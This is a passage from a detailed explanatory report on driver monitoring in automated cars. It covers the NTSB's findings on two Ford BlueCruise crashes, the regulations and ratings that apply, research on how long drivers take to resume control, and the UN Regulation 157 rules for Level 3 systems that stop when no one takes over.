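Her speed also left her much less time to brake. On the curved road, the Elantra would have been visible from at least 524 feet (160 metres) away if nothing had blocked the view. At 71 mph, that leaves about 2.8 seconds to start braking hard enough to stop in time, compared with 6.5 seconds at 45 mph. The car that swerved may have hidden the Elantra for part of this distance, but the NTSB could not tell when it changed lanes, because the Ford stored only two seconds of data on vehicles ahead.

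The NTSB names impairment and distraction as the probable cause, with speeding as a contributing factor. It also holds Ford partly responsible for allowing BlueCruise to run without the feature that limits speed to the posted limit plus a tolerance. The Ford did not brake in this crash either, and its cruise control was not designed to slow at that speed for vehicles that were already stationary.

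### What rules and ratings ask for

Europe now requires some form of distraction warning in every new car, but the United States does not. Two rating programmes set the most detailed criteria. Carmakers may ignore them, but their cars then receive a worse score.

| Rule or rating | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| EU distraction warning | Law for new models since 2024 and for all new cars since July 2026 | Gaze monitoring and a warning, in manual as well as automated driving |
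| UN Regulation 171 | Approval rules for Level 2 systems in countries that apply them | Monitoring of the driver's engagement, with escalating warnings |
| Euro NCAP | Voluntary rating | Single long looks, repeated short ones, phone use, drowsiness, sleep, other impairment and unresponsive drivers |
| IIHS | Voluntary rating | Accuracy of eye and head tracking, detection of a held phone and resistance to tampering |
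| China's planned standard | Published in draft in September 2025 | Monitoring of the driver's hands and gaze in Level 2 systems |
| United States | No federal requirement | None |

EU law requires carmakers to fit a distraction warning to sell a car in the EU, but they need to meet the Euro NCAP criteria only to earn rating points. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026), a summary by a road-safety campaign group, describes the new test programme as the biggest revision in more than a decade. According to Auto Express, a British car magazine, driver monitoring is now worth 25 points, whereas distraction and drowsiness alerts were previously worth 2.

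Warnings earn only some of those points, and the rest depend on what else the car does about the driver's condition. Euro NCAP wants the collision warning or emergency braking to become more sensitive within a second of the driver looking away, so that it acts at least 0.2 seconds earlier than it would for an attentive driver. A car at 50 mph covers about 4.4 metres in that time. If the earlier action is hard braking, a collision that would have happened at 19 mph happens at about 6 mph instead. Earlier braking also works without the driver's cooperation. It would not have helped in San Antonio or Philadelphia, however, because the Fords' sensors did not identify the stopped cars as hazards in time.

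A driver may count as unresponsive if they do not look back at the road within three seconds of a distraction warning, or if their eyes stay closed for six seconds. To earn the points for this, the car must then stay in its lane and keep its distance while slowing to a stop or to below 10 km/h.

The laboratories run the basic distraction checks with the driver steering by hand, so the checks test whether the camera works but provide little evidence of how people behave after an hour of automated driving. Assisted driving has a separate grading, and a car that offers it must earn at least half of the driver-monitoring marks in that grading before it can score any monitoring points in the main rating.

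IIHS published its first ratings of partial automation safeguards in March 2024 and rated 11 of 14 systems poor. The NTSB notes that IIHS and Consumer Reports, a consumer organisation that also rates these systems, disagree about some vehicles. Both organisations find that carmakers vary a great deal, but they have no common standard for good monitoring.

### The NTSB's recommendations and Ford's reply

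In letters dated 14 April 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require driver monitoring in every new car with Level 2 automation. The system would have to warn about short glances away from the road that add up over time, distinguish looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and time its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. The first two requirements correspond closely to the San Antonio and Philadelphia crashes.

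The agency asked Ford to make the same three changes in its new cars. It also wants BlueCruise to run only with emergency braking on, and to allow less speeding when the road is complicated. It asked the Transportation Department for guidelines on partial automation, including maximum speeds that reflect what a system can handle. It repeated an earlier recommendation that all new vehicles detect a driver impaired by alcohol and prevent or limit driving. NHTSA missed the deadline Congress set for a rule on such technology.

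The NTSB investigates and recommends but cannot compel anyone to act, and its previous push for a monitoring standard moved slowly. In 2020 it asked NHTSA and SAE International to develop one together. SAE International never replied. NHTSA told investigators in July 2025 that it had the expertise to write a standard alone, and it presented early research results that November. But according to the NTSB, NHTSA had made no progress towards a regulation by the time of the report.

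Ford's public reply was polite but noncommittal. The company promised to take the recommendations "under serious consideration" and pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to Skores's CNN report, *NTSB says ‘automation overreliance’ contributed to fatal SUV crashes in 2024*. That describes the findings fairly, but it is a weak defence because the countdown in San Antonio reset as Ford had designed it to, and the investigators criticised that design.

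The findings apply to version 1.0 of the software, and Ford has since reached version 1.4 (Dnistran, *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*). A second-generation system will arrive next year in an electric pickup, the Fathom, and will drive from on-ramp to off-ramp under the driver's supervision (Levin, *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD*). If it handles interchanges well, the driver will have less to do between ramps, and monitoring the driver will matter more.

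### Whether stricter monitoring works

Reminders change where drivers look, but it is much less certain that they make drivers respond better. In the Swedish test-track experiment by Victor and colleagues, some drivers watched the road continuously and still hit the obstacle. A camera tracking their eyes would have correctly recorded that they were looking at the road, and would have classed them as attentive.

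Any one carmaker's crash counts are too small to show whether a better camera system reduces crashes. Ford sent NHTSA 18 reports of crashes with Level 2 systems for the 19 months from June 2024 to December 2025, according to the NTSB. If a better camera system halved this to nine over the next 19 months, with the same amount of driving, the drop would still be hard to distinguish from chance, which alone would produce a difference at least that large about one time in eight. Carmakers also don't learn of every crash, so a change in the count could reflect a change in reporting. The EU requirement covers far more cars, but its effect will be hard to isolate because newer cars differ from older ones in many other ways.

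Some systems also keep drivers involved by sharing the steering, which doesn't depend on detecting inattention. The driver can adjust the car's position without switching the automation off. Fuchs, Sakai and Tamura (2024), cited by the NTSB, found that this made lane-keeping less precise but improved drivers' engagement. When the car wanders slightly, the driver has a reason to keep steering. BlueCruise also allows small steering corrections, but neither driver was making any before the crashes, so allowing them is evidently not enough to keep drivers engaged.

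Too many alerts can also annoy drivers, who will then stop taking them seriously. Good drivers check their mirrors and look over their shoulders before changing lanes, but a simple timer cannot distinguish this from distraction. For glances at mirrors and instruments, Euro NCAP therefore awards points only for making braking and lane-keeping more sensitive, not for warnings. It also lets a carmaker suppress distraction warnings for the rest of a trip once the driver has acknowledged the first, if the car adjusts its safety systems instead. This spares attentive drivers unnecessary warnings, but it also removes warnings for drivers who have just needed one. Testers note irrelevant alerts during a drive on public roads, and Euro NCAP may withhold points from a feature that drivers would find seriously objectionable.

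The Ford investigation gives some support to the objection that cameras intrude. The camera system normally stores detailed gaze data only after a crash, hard braking by the driver or automatic emergency braking, when it also keeps a photograph of the driver. But Ford also runs a programme in which randomly selected cars send data over the air each time the monitoring changes state, giving the time, the speed and whether the driver's eyes were on the road. Drivers must agree to share data before first using BlueCruise, though owners can withdraw later and keep the feature.

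Investigators also relied on these records to work out what happened in San Antonio. The driver remembered no alerts and told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. Without the gaze data, investigators could not have tested his account and would probably not have discovered that the countdown kept resetting. The NTSB now wants every Level 2 car to record its alerts to the driver and any faults in the monitoring. A car could do this without keeping photographs or sending anything to its maker before a crash.

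## The takeover request and the seconds after it

The driver gets no signal in a silent failure. When the system does send a takeover request, the outcome depends on how long the driver needs to respond and how much time is left. Most of the research concerns Level 3, where the driver is allowed to look away.

### From the request to stable control

A takeover begins when the system detects a limit, such as a blocked lane or the end of its operating domain. It then alerts the driver, usually with a sound and a message on the instrument panel. The driver looks up, puts down whatever they were holding, and moves their hands to the wheel and a foot to the pedals. Meanwhile, they work out how far away the obstacle is, whether it is moving and whether there is a car alongside. Then they choose between braking and steering and make the first deliberate input. They may need several more seconds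 to steer steadily and regain awareness of the traffic around them.

These steps overlap, and their order varies from driver to driver. In *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) observed 30 Volvo employees on public roads near Gothenburg. After 72% of the takeover requests, they looked first at the instrument panel.

Researchers have to decide which movement ends the takeover time. A hand on the wheel is easy to detect but may be little more than a reflex. In *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues therefore counted only steering beyond 2 degrees or pressing the brake pedal beyond 10%, because smaller inputs just steady the car or barely slow it. Many later experiments used the same thresholds, but others counted a button press, so results aren't always comparable across experiments.

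The time budget starts with the same request. If a driver has seven seconds and makes the first deliberate input after three, four seconds remain for braking or changing lanes. Some cars give drivers far less time. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes road tests in which two cars drifting out of their lane gave a warning only about half a second before they left it. Hardly anyone could respond in that time unless they were already steering.

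### How long drivers take

The most thorough compilation of takeover times is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), a meta-analysis of 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It contains 520 average times, each for one group of drivers in one set of conditions. They range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72 seconds. Much of this range comes from differences in what researchers asked drivers to do. In the slowest case, drivers had a 60-second countdown and no reason to hurry. In one of the fastest, they only had to brake when a red stop sign appeared, which took an average of 0.87 seconds.

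Many of the studies compared two conditions directly. The following table gives the average differences.

| Change in conditions | Effect on mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic nearby* | +0.49 s |
| Looking at something that isn't handheld | +0.29 s |
| Being able to anticipate the request* | −0.54 s |
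| Getting a request rather than having to notice the event | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Sound or vibration rather than a visual signal alone* | −1.41 s |

*Based on five or fewer studies.

At 130 km/h (81 mph), a car travels 48 metres in the extra 1.33 seconds that drivers using a handheld device need to take over. One explanation is that moving the arms back to the wheel takes longer than noticing and understanding the signal. Zhang and colleagues conclude that drivers shouldn't use handheld devices where an urgent takeover is possible, and suggest a mounted display instead. They found no consistent effect of age, even though some studies compared groups with average ages of about 20 and 70. Older people react more slowly in simple tests, but they may be more cautious and take over promptly even when they don't have to.

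Drivers with a longer time budget use the extra time to check the mirrors or adjust their seat, so takeover time reflects when they choose to take over as well as how quickly they can. A short takeover time may therefore be a sign of danger, and designers who try to minimise it could encourage hasty reactions.

*Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) examined unhurried takeovers, like those before a planned exit. In a simulator at 70 mph, 26 drivers either watched the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to Eureka Magazine's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. Reading made their takeover times longer and more variable. *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet*, by Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues, reports that the median unhurried takeover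 took 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer than the median takeover under time pressure, depending on what the driver was doing.

The UK Department for Transport's *Regaining Situational Awareness as a User in Charge* (2025) tested a broader group: 97 people, chosen to represent the country's drivers, in simulators at University College London (UCL) and Loughborough University. After two to four minutes of automated driving, they had to take over "as soon as you feel ready and safe to do so". With nothing else to do, they took 3.1 to 3.6 seconds on average. Playing Tetris on a handheld phone raised this to 4.6 seconds at UCL and 5.3 at Loughborough. Individual times ranged from 0.70 to 24.40 seconds, and the slowest driver had been reading a magazine.

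### What the average hides

Takeover times have a long tail. Most drivers respond within a few seconds, but a few take much longer, and they are the ones most likely to crash. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, has roughly this shape. As an illustration, suppose the median is 2.5 seconds and the spread parameter, sigma, is 0.5. The share of drivers who need longer than *t* seconds is then

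*P*(*T* > *t*) = 1 − Φ( ln(*t* / 2.5) / 0.5 )

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For seven seconds, the expression in brackets is 2.06 and the share is about 2%. For ten seconds, it is 2.77 and the share is about 0.3%. The mean is 2.8 seconds, close to the figure in the meta-analysis. An ordinary bell curve with the same mean and standard deviation would put only about one driver in a million above ten seconds, instead of one in 360.

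The first deliberate input also has to come early enough to be useful. At 130 km/h a car covers 36.1 metres a second and needs 93 metres to stop when braking hard at 7 m/s². If a stopped vehicle blocks the lane and the car doesn't slow down by itself, a driver with a seven-second time budget has to start braking within 4.4 seconds of the takeover request to stop in time. With a ten-second budget, the driver has 7.4 seconds to start braking.

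| Time budget | Distance at 130 km/h | Drivers who make no input before the limit | Drivers who brake too late to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 s | 253 m | 2% | 13% |
| 10 s | 361 m | 0.3% | 1.5% |

Seven seconds is well over twice the average takeover time, yet about one driver in eight would start braking too late. Some of them could still steer round the obstacle or hit it at a lower speed. Ten seconds is much safer, but the car would have to detect the obstacle from 361 metres away, which is at or beyond the range of many sensors.

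Two groups with the same average can also have very different risks. If sigma is 0.7 instead of 0.5 and the mean stays at 2.8 seconds, the share of drivers who need more than ten seconds rises from 0.3% to 1.6%. The British results suggest an even longer tail. Magazine readers at UCL had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 3.39, and a lognormal curve with those values puts about 6% of them above ten seconds. The 6% is a rough estimate, because the times for many activities clustered around two or three values, and some people probably took longer because they were under no pressure.

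Published averages can also be too low because drivers who never respond have no takeover time to include. For such reasons, Zhang and colleagues say that their analysis can't be used to choose a safe time budget. But they found that takeover times tend to vary more in conditions with slower averages (a correlation of 0.82), so an average gives some information about the slowest responses. The University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), which announced Eriksson and Stanton's results, advises designers to consider the whole range of times.

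### Five seconds or seven

Gold and colleagues studied what drivers do with extra time before a takeover. In a BMW simulator, 32 of the company's employees rode in an automated car at 120 km/h while doing a visual search task on a tablet or a screen in the centre console. The researchers had told them that the system was flawless and that they didn't need to watch it unless it requested a takeover. Then the car ahead swerved, revealing an accident in their lane. At the same moment, their own car requested a takeover, either five or seven seconds before it would hit the wreck. A separate group drove the same route manually.

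| Result | 5 s | 7 s |
|---|---|---|
| First deliberate braking after the request | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First deliberate steering after the request | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration when driving by hand | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Drivers given seven seconds used part of the extra time to decide and the rest to manoeuvre more gently. They were more likely than the five-second group to steer round the wreck without braking. Three people in the five-second group stopped unnecessarily or swerved onto the hard shoulder. Only a minority of either group looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. The next lane happened to be empty, but if it hadn't been, those who didn't look could have hit a car in their blind spot.

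The samples were small, with 28 drivers left in the automated group and 13 in the manual one. The difference in peak acceleration between the two time budgets could easily be due to chance. The difference between automated and manual driving is more convincing, and it remained even when drivers had two more seconds.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reports that a meta-analysis by Weaver and DeLucia (2022) also found that the time budget significantly affects how quickly and how well drivers take over.

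Pipkorn objects to the comparison with manual driving because, in experiments like this one, the obstacle appears at the same moment as the takeover request. The manual drivers already have their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road, while the drivers using automation first have to get ready. Some of the harsher braking and steering may therefore come from that delay rather than from poor awareness or a loss of skill.

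To test this, Pipkorn separated the two events on a test track. The car requested a takeover either 18 or 9 seconds before it would reach a stationary object, but the vehicle ahead hid the object until about three seconds before. The car had allowed the drivers to look away from the road, yet all of them avoided the object and drove about as well as people who had been using adaptive cruise control. In the same manoeuvre, 28% of the drivers studied by Victor and colleagues crashed, even though they were supposed to be watching the road. They had no takeover request to warn them.

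This result is encouraging for transfers that a system can plan. It applies less to sudden hazards, because a car whose view is blocked could give such an early warning only with an updated map or a message from another vehicle. The shorter of Pipkorn's two time budgets was also longer than the seven seconds in the simulator, so the extra time may explain part of the improvement.

### How large the time budget should be

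Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles to find out how much time a car should give. They divide it into two parts:

*time budget = takeover time + buffer*

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first deliberate input, for steadying the car and completing the manoeuvre. The designer has to choose it in advance and add it to the predicted takeover time to get the time budget. In the experiments the review lists as examples, researchers tried budgets of 2 to 60 seconds and recommended 5 to 15. In the ten experiments that also reported takeover times, the recommended budget consisted, on average, of 2.65 seconds of takeover time and a buffer of 6.00 seconds.

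The 6.00 seconds is a weak basis for a design. In eight of the ten experiments, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested. Comparing four seconds with seven can show that seven is better, but not that it is enough. One experiment recommended 15 seconds, which raises the average. Without it, the buffer would be 5.3 seconds.

A study by Li, Wang and colleagues (2021), described in the review, gives more direct evidence. It compared buffers of three, four, five and six seconds and found that four was the shortest that kept collisions within a preset limit. With the illustrative spread used above, a seven-second budget would leave only 64% of drivers with at least four seconds, while a ten-second budget would leave 96% with that much.

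Drivers who have too little time to take over brake hard, skip their mirror checks or crash. If the request comes too early, a driver may see an ordinary road, take the request for a false alarm and go back to watching a film. An early request also takes away time that the driver could have spent on something else. Liang and colleagues therefore propose an inverted U, in which results improve as the time budget grows beyond the takeover time, peak and then slowly decline.

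Experiments support the rising half of this curve well, but nobody has measured the whole curve. The evidence for a decline is mixed. One study in the review found little gain in safety beyond ten seconds, but in another, older people preferred 45 seconds to 15. On Pipkorn's test track, drivers with an 18-second budget responded earliest, often braking before the object came into view. For planned takeovers, a long budget is probably more inconvenient than dangerous, provided the message includes the reason for the early request.

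The right time budget also depends on speed. The review cites an experiment in which seven seconds was too long at 80 km/h but suitable between 100 and 130 km/h. A fixed budget can therefore annoy drivers in slow traffic and leave them barely enough time on a fast road.

### Sound, vibration and staged requests

A driver who is reading is unlikely to notice a purely visual request. Sound reaches drivers wherever they are looking, and seat vibration can reach someone who is listening to something else. Yoon and colleagues (2019) compared these signals in urgent takeovers and found the following mean times.

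| Signal | During a phone conversation | While watching a video |
|---|---|---|
| Visual | 2.56 s | 2.42 s |
| Vibration | 2.49 s | 2.18 s |
| Sound | 2.32 s | 2.23 s |
| Visual and vibration | 2.15 s | 1.88 s |
| Visual and sound | 2.11 s | 1.97 s |
| Vibration and sound | 2.18 s | 2.05 s |
| All three | 2.22 s | 1.95 s |

Two signals worked better than one, but a third added nothing. The largest gap in either column is about half a second, while individual times had a standard deviation of about one second. The meta-analysis found a much bigger disadvantage for visual signals, 1.41 seconds, but it was based on only a few studies. Once a car uses sound, refining the signal further will probably save little time. Zhang and colleagues would prefer that engineers work on longer-range sensors and on preparing and training drivers.

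The content and position of the message may matter more for what drivers do next. A message on the instrument panel draws their eyes away from the road, as Tesla's on-screen reminders did. Projecting it onto the windscreen might avoid this. *Effects of Presentation Form and Presentation Timing in AR-HUD Takeover Displays* (2026) compared projected messages that gave all the information at once with others that added the reason and the instructions later. Its participants watched recorded video and had no car to control, so the experiment can't show which version leads to a better takeover.

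When a system can predict a limit well in advance, it can make the request in stages. An early notice gives the driver time to finish a paragraph and put the laptop away, and a later one tells them to take the wheel. *When there is no rush to take over* evaluates such a design for motorway exits. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, where some participants had been allowed to sleep, the simulated car announced a 30-second countdown, repeated a tone every five seconds, made the tone continuous near the end and then stopped. Staging could prevent a request with a long time budget from seeming like a false alarm. But drivers might learn to ignore the first stage, just as Tesla drivers learned the timing of their reminders.

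### Adapting the request to the driver

A car with a driver-facing camera could issue the takeover request earlier when the driver is absorbed in a game and later when they are looking at the road. It would have to predict the takeover time from the driver's posture and gaze, the traffic and the situation ahead. Pipkorn's road experiment provides some evidence that gaze would help, because drivers who were looking away from the road when the request came were generally slower at every step of the takeover.

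Predicting how well someone will take over is harder. Liang, Kästle and colleagues (2025), in *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, analysed 466 simulator takeovers by 57 people. Awareness of the situation helped them respond faster, but the quality of the takeover depended more on spare capacity (the difference between what a driver can do and what the situation demands), which a camera can't easily measure.

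No prediction can extend the range of the car's sensors. If the car is travelling at 130 km/h and they first detect an obstacle 253 metres ahead, it can give the driver more than seven seconds only by slowing down. At 100 km/h, the car takes 9.1 seconds to cover the same distance. Alternatively, the system could keep the driver's takeover time short from the start, for example by not allowing handheld games at high speed or in dense traffic.

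### Awareness and steering after the takeover

In Pipkorn's experiment on public roads, a hidden driver in the back seat imitated an automated system, and each participant received four takeover requests. All participants switched the automation off within ten seconds, the time that international rules for Level 3 allow before the car starts to stop by itself. But their attention to the road didn't return to its normal level until 15 seconds after the request, and a car at 130 km/h covers 542 metres in that time. About 5% of participants switched the automation off at least once without first looking ahead.

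Pipkorn also cites a simulator study by Merat and colleagues (2014), in which some drivers got a request because they had been looking away for at least ten seconds. They spent 58% of the time looking at the centre of the road between five and ten seconds after the automation switched off, and this rose to 80% after 15 to 20 seconds.

Steering seems to recover sooner. In two earlier studies in real traffic (Naujoks et al., 2019; Rydström et al., 2022), drivers' steering and lane position quickly became similar to those in manual driving. A car that measured readiness by steering alone would therefore overestimate how prepared a driver was to change lanes.

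In the British experiment, people who had just taken over looked mainly at the road and the speedometer and rarely checked the mirrors. Some kept eating or holding a pen as they drove. Phones caused the most trouble. At UCL, only 12% of those playing Tetris stopped and put the phone away, compared with 83% at Loughborough.

The way drivers took control may explain part of this difference. At UCL, any movement of the wheel or pedals gave drivers control. At Loughborough, drivers had to say "Ready to drive", and a researcher then gave them control. Having to say this may have prompted them to put the phone down first. The two groups also used different simulators, and the Loughborough group had only 24 people, so this explanation needs a direct test.

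Requiring drivers to confirm a takeover deliberately also has drawbacks. In another of Pipkorn's test-track experiments, drivers had to hold down two buttons for about 0.6 seconds to switch the automation off. After 14 minutes of automated driving, 4 of the 17 participants failed at the first attempt, although all had succeeded after a shorter drive. Pipkorn suggests that a camera could stop drivers from switching off the system until they have looked ahead. This would prevent some careless takeovers, but a camera that misread the driver's gaze in an emergency could block an urgently needed input.

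### From the simulator to the road

Simulators may make takeovers look worse than they would be on a real road. Drivers feel no danger, so they have less reason to hurry. They may also brake or steer too sharply because the simulator doesn't reproduce the forces they would normally feel. The sudden obstacles and short time budgets in many experiments are also more demanding than a planned exit.

In other ways, simulators make drivers look better than they would on the road. Participants are usually alert, know that researchers are watching and expect a request from the car. Most of the studies in the meta-analysis (92 of 129) tested the same people in several conditions, and drivers' second takeover is about one second faster than their first. The 57 drivers in the study of spare capacity each took over nine times, always within a minute of switching the automation on. A commuter might get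 their first urgent request in months after an hour of watching films. The effect of a longer drive is uncertain. Pipkorn found little difference between 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation, apart from the trouble with the buttons, but cites two studies in which longer drives led to worse takeovers.

The meta-analysis can't show whether simulator results apply to real roads. It found no significant effect of simulator realism on takeover time, but only five of the 129 studies used a real car, and the analysis grouped these with the most realistic simulators.

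Responses seem much faster in carmakers' road data, but these data come largely from trained test drivers, who are paid to watch a prototype and expect it to fail. Favarò and colleagues (2019) collected 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, with average response times between 0.83 and 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall mean of 1.14 seconds and treat the contrast with 2.72 seconds as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results. But the difference between a test driver and someone reading a magazine could explain the whole gap, so we can't use the 1.14-second mean to predict how quickly a commuter would respond.

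A few road studies come closer to ordinary use. Pipkorn's participants worked for a carmaker and had practised, but they were not test drivers and did not work on automated driving. Rydström and colleagues gave takeover requests in congested San Francisco traffic to people with no training or experience. These participants resumed driving safely but took significantly longer. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson observed 16 people on a public highway in a car that imitated both Level 2 and Level 3, mainly to study how they behaved when one vehicle offered several levels.

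Road studies of ordinary drivers remain scarce. The British experiment recruited a broad sample but used simulators. *Driver Takeover Performance under Different Driving Contexts and Non-Driving Tasks* also used simulation to compare highway and city takeovers by 18 people. Researchers can't ethically create an urgent hazard in real traffic, so the most dangerous takeovers are the least likely to be studied there.

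Manufacturers of Level 3 cars could fill much of this gap by publishing the time of every takeover request and response, including the requests that nobody answered. If 0.3% of drivers take longer than ten seconds, observing 100 such cases would require more than 30,000 takeovers, far more than any experiment has recorded.

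## Systems that let the driver look away, and what they do if nobody takes over

If nobody answers a takeover request, a Level 3 car has to bring itself to a stop. The most detailed public rules for this stop are in *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), which sets the conditions for approving "automated lane keeping systems", in practice Level 3 systems for highways. The original version took effect in January 2021 and allowed speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), which limited the systems largely to traffic jams. Amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h (81 mph) and allowed the car to change lanes by itself. According to the United Nations treaty record, 57 parties apply the regulation, including the European Union, the United Kingdom, Japan and South Korea, but not the United States or China.

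### What the car must handle without the driver

The system may drive only on roads that are closed to pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its top speed depends on how far ahead its sensors can reliably detect an object. The minimum detection distance is 46 metres for 60 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h.

The figures for higher speeds assume braking at 5 m/s². Stopping from 130 km/h then takes about 130 metres, so a system with a range of 150 metres has 20 metres, or roughly half a second, to detect the object and start braking. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², braking alone would take 163 metres. The regulation requires the car to drive more slowly in such conditions, and with the same range it would have to stay below about 117 km/h.

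A car at 130 km/h covers 150 metres in 4.2 seconds, which is too little time for someone reading a book to take over and stop. The regulation therefore requires the system to be able to stop completely behind a stationary vehicle or a blocked lane at every speed at which it operates. Ford's cruise control in 2022 would not have met this requirement, because it disregarded stationary vehicles when the car was travelling above 65 mph.

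If braking at less than 5 m/s² can't prevent a collision, the car must carry out an emergency manoeuvre. It brakes as hard as necessary, and may swerve into the next lane if its sensors cover the front, side and rear and swerving is at least as safe as braking. For example, the car ahead might swerve away and reveal a stopped vehicle 110 metres away. At 130 km/h, the car must brake at 5.9 m/s² or more to stop in time, so this counts as an emergency. Braking at 7 m/s² takes 93 metres, which leaves about half a second to react. A computer may react in that time, but a person who first has to look up almost certainly won't. The system continues to drive after the emergency.

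The United Nations text also defines when the car must avoid a slower vehicle that cuts in front of it. If the difference in speed is *v* metres per second, the car must avoid a crash whenever the time to collision is longer than

*v* / (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds

The first term corresponds to braking at 6 m/s², and the second is a delay before the braking takes effect. For a vehicle travelling 36 km/h (10 m/s) slower, the result is 1.18 seconds, or a gap of about 12 metres. The other vehicle's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. Where no specific formula applies, the system must do at least as well as a competent and careful human driver.

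### How the car checks that someone can take over

The driver must stay in the seat with the belt fastened. If the driver unbuckles or leaves the seat for more than a second, the car requests a takeover. The car must also check for signs that the driver could respond, such as blinking, deliberate head or body movements, or use of the driver's controls. If it hasn't detected at least two of these signs in the last 30 seconds, it gives a warning. If the warning continues for 15 seconds, the car requests a takeover.

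These checks allow the driver to read for an hour without looking up. They are meant to detect a driver who has fallen asleep or collapsed. With the slowest timing the regulation permits, a driver who fell asleep would get a warning after 30 seconds and a request to take over 15 seconds later, and the car would begin to stop at least 10 seconds after that. At 130 km/h, the car would travel nearly two kilometres in those 55 seconds. A camera that recognises closed eyes could react much sooner.

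When the car requests a takeover, it must switch off films and games on its built-in screens. It can't do this on a phone the driver is holding, and handheld devices delay takeovers more than mounted ones.

The driver can take over by pressing a switch, steering with enough force, or braking or accelerating while holding the wheel. During a takeover request, taking hold of the wheel is also enough if the car confirms that the driver is looking at the road or mirrors or has turned their head towards the driving task. This is close to the gaze check that Pipkorn proposed, although a driver can still take over without it by steering hard enough. The car is not allowed to fall back to cruise control and lane centring after the takeover, so the driver gets the whole task back at once, apart from steering corrections that fade out and aids such as emergency braking.

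### An unanswered request, second by second

Suppose a Level 3 car is travelling at 95 km/h (59 mph) when rain starts to become too heavy for the system to handle, and the driver has just fainted. The following table shows the earliest times at which the regulation normally lets the car act, if it keeps its speed until it begins the minimal risk manoeuvre and then brakes steadily at 4 m/s².

| Time after the request | What the car does | Speed | Distance since the request |
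|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Shows a picture of hands on a steering wheel, adds a sound or vibration, and keeps driving | 95 km/h | 0 m |
| 4 s | Has escalated the request by now and added a physical warning, such as vibration | 95 km/h | 106 m |
| 10 s | Begins the minimal risk manoeuvre, turns on the hazard lights and makes the warning more urgent | 95 km/h | 264 m |
| 13 s | May begin to change lanes towards a safer stopping place | 52 km/h | 325 m |
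| 16.6 s | Comes to a standstill, if it has stayed in its lane | 0 km/h | 351 m |

The ten seconds are a minimum. The regulation lets manufacturers design the car to wait longer, and the car may slow down in the meantime. It should normally brake no harder than 4 m/s² during the manoeuvre, but it may brake harder for a moment to rouse the driver. Many designs would brake more gently than in the table, and a car that moves to the shoulder would take longer to stop. After a severe failure, such as a loss of power, the car can begin stopping without waiting the ten seconds.

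The driver can still take over while the car is slowing. Once it has stopped, the system switches itself off, the hazard lights stay on, and the car won't move without manual input. The driver can use the system again only after restarting the car. In the British simulator experiments, the slowest participant took 24.4 seconds to take over. By then, the car in the table would have been stationary for almost eight seconds.

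For a planned event such as an exit, the request must come early enough for the car to stop before the exit if nobody responds. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in ten seconds and needs another 163 metres to stop when braking at 4 m/s², so the request must come at least about 524 metres before the exit. A manufacturer would probably announce the exit much earlier, so that the driver has time to finish a task such as writing an email.

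### Stopping in a live lane

A car that stops in its lane because nobody took over becomes a stationary obstacle, the kind that partly automated cars are worst at detecting. The driver immediately behind sees it slow down with its hazard lights on and has a good chance of stopping, but drivers who arrive later find it already stopped. In a lane that carries 1,200 vehicles an hour, 200 would have to notice and avoid it within ten minutes.

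In a traffic jam this risk is small because the surrounding vehicles are also slow, so stopping in the lane was a reasonable default in the first version of the regulation. The amended version requires cars that drive faster than 60 km/h to be able to change lanes during the manoeuvre. They must choose the stopping place that reduces the risk most in the circumstances, which could still be their own lane.

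How often cars block a lane like this depends on the slowest drivers. Suppose 100,000 cars each request one takeover a day, and drivers' takeover times follow the curve in the previous section, with a median of 2.5 seconds. About 300 cars a day would begin to stop after ten seconds, and about 8 would come to a standstill before the driver acted. If the mean stayed the same but the spread parameter were 0.7 instead of 0.5, about 1,600 would begin to stop and about 200 would come to a standstill.

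The hard shoulder is usually a better place to stop than a traffic lane, but the car may have to cross several lanes of heavy traffic to reach it. Some bridges and work zones have no shoulder. The regulation requires the car to signal first and to allow for vehicles approaching from behind, including any on the shoulder. If the shoulder is too narrow, the car may stop on the line between the shoulder and the traffic.

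Traffic behind the car is also hard to judge on roads without a speed limit. Under the 2023 text, if the car detected no vehicle in a lane, designers had to assume that one could be approaching from just outside sensor range at up to 160 km/h. Some drivers on German motorways go much faster. In June 2025 the UN forum restricted ordinary lane changes, such as those for overtaking, to roads where the car can assess and handle the speed of approaching vehicles, according to *UN R157* (2022), a GlobalAutoRegs web page that tracks changes to the regulation.

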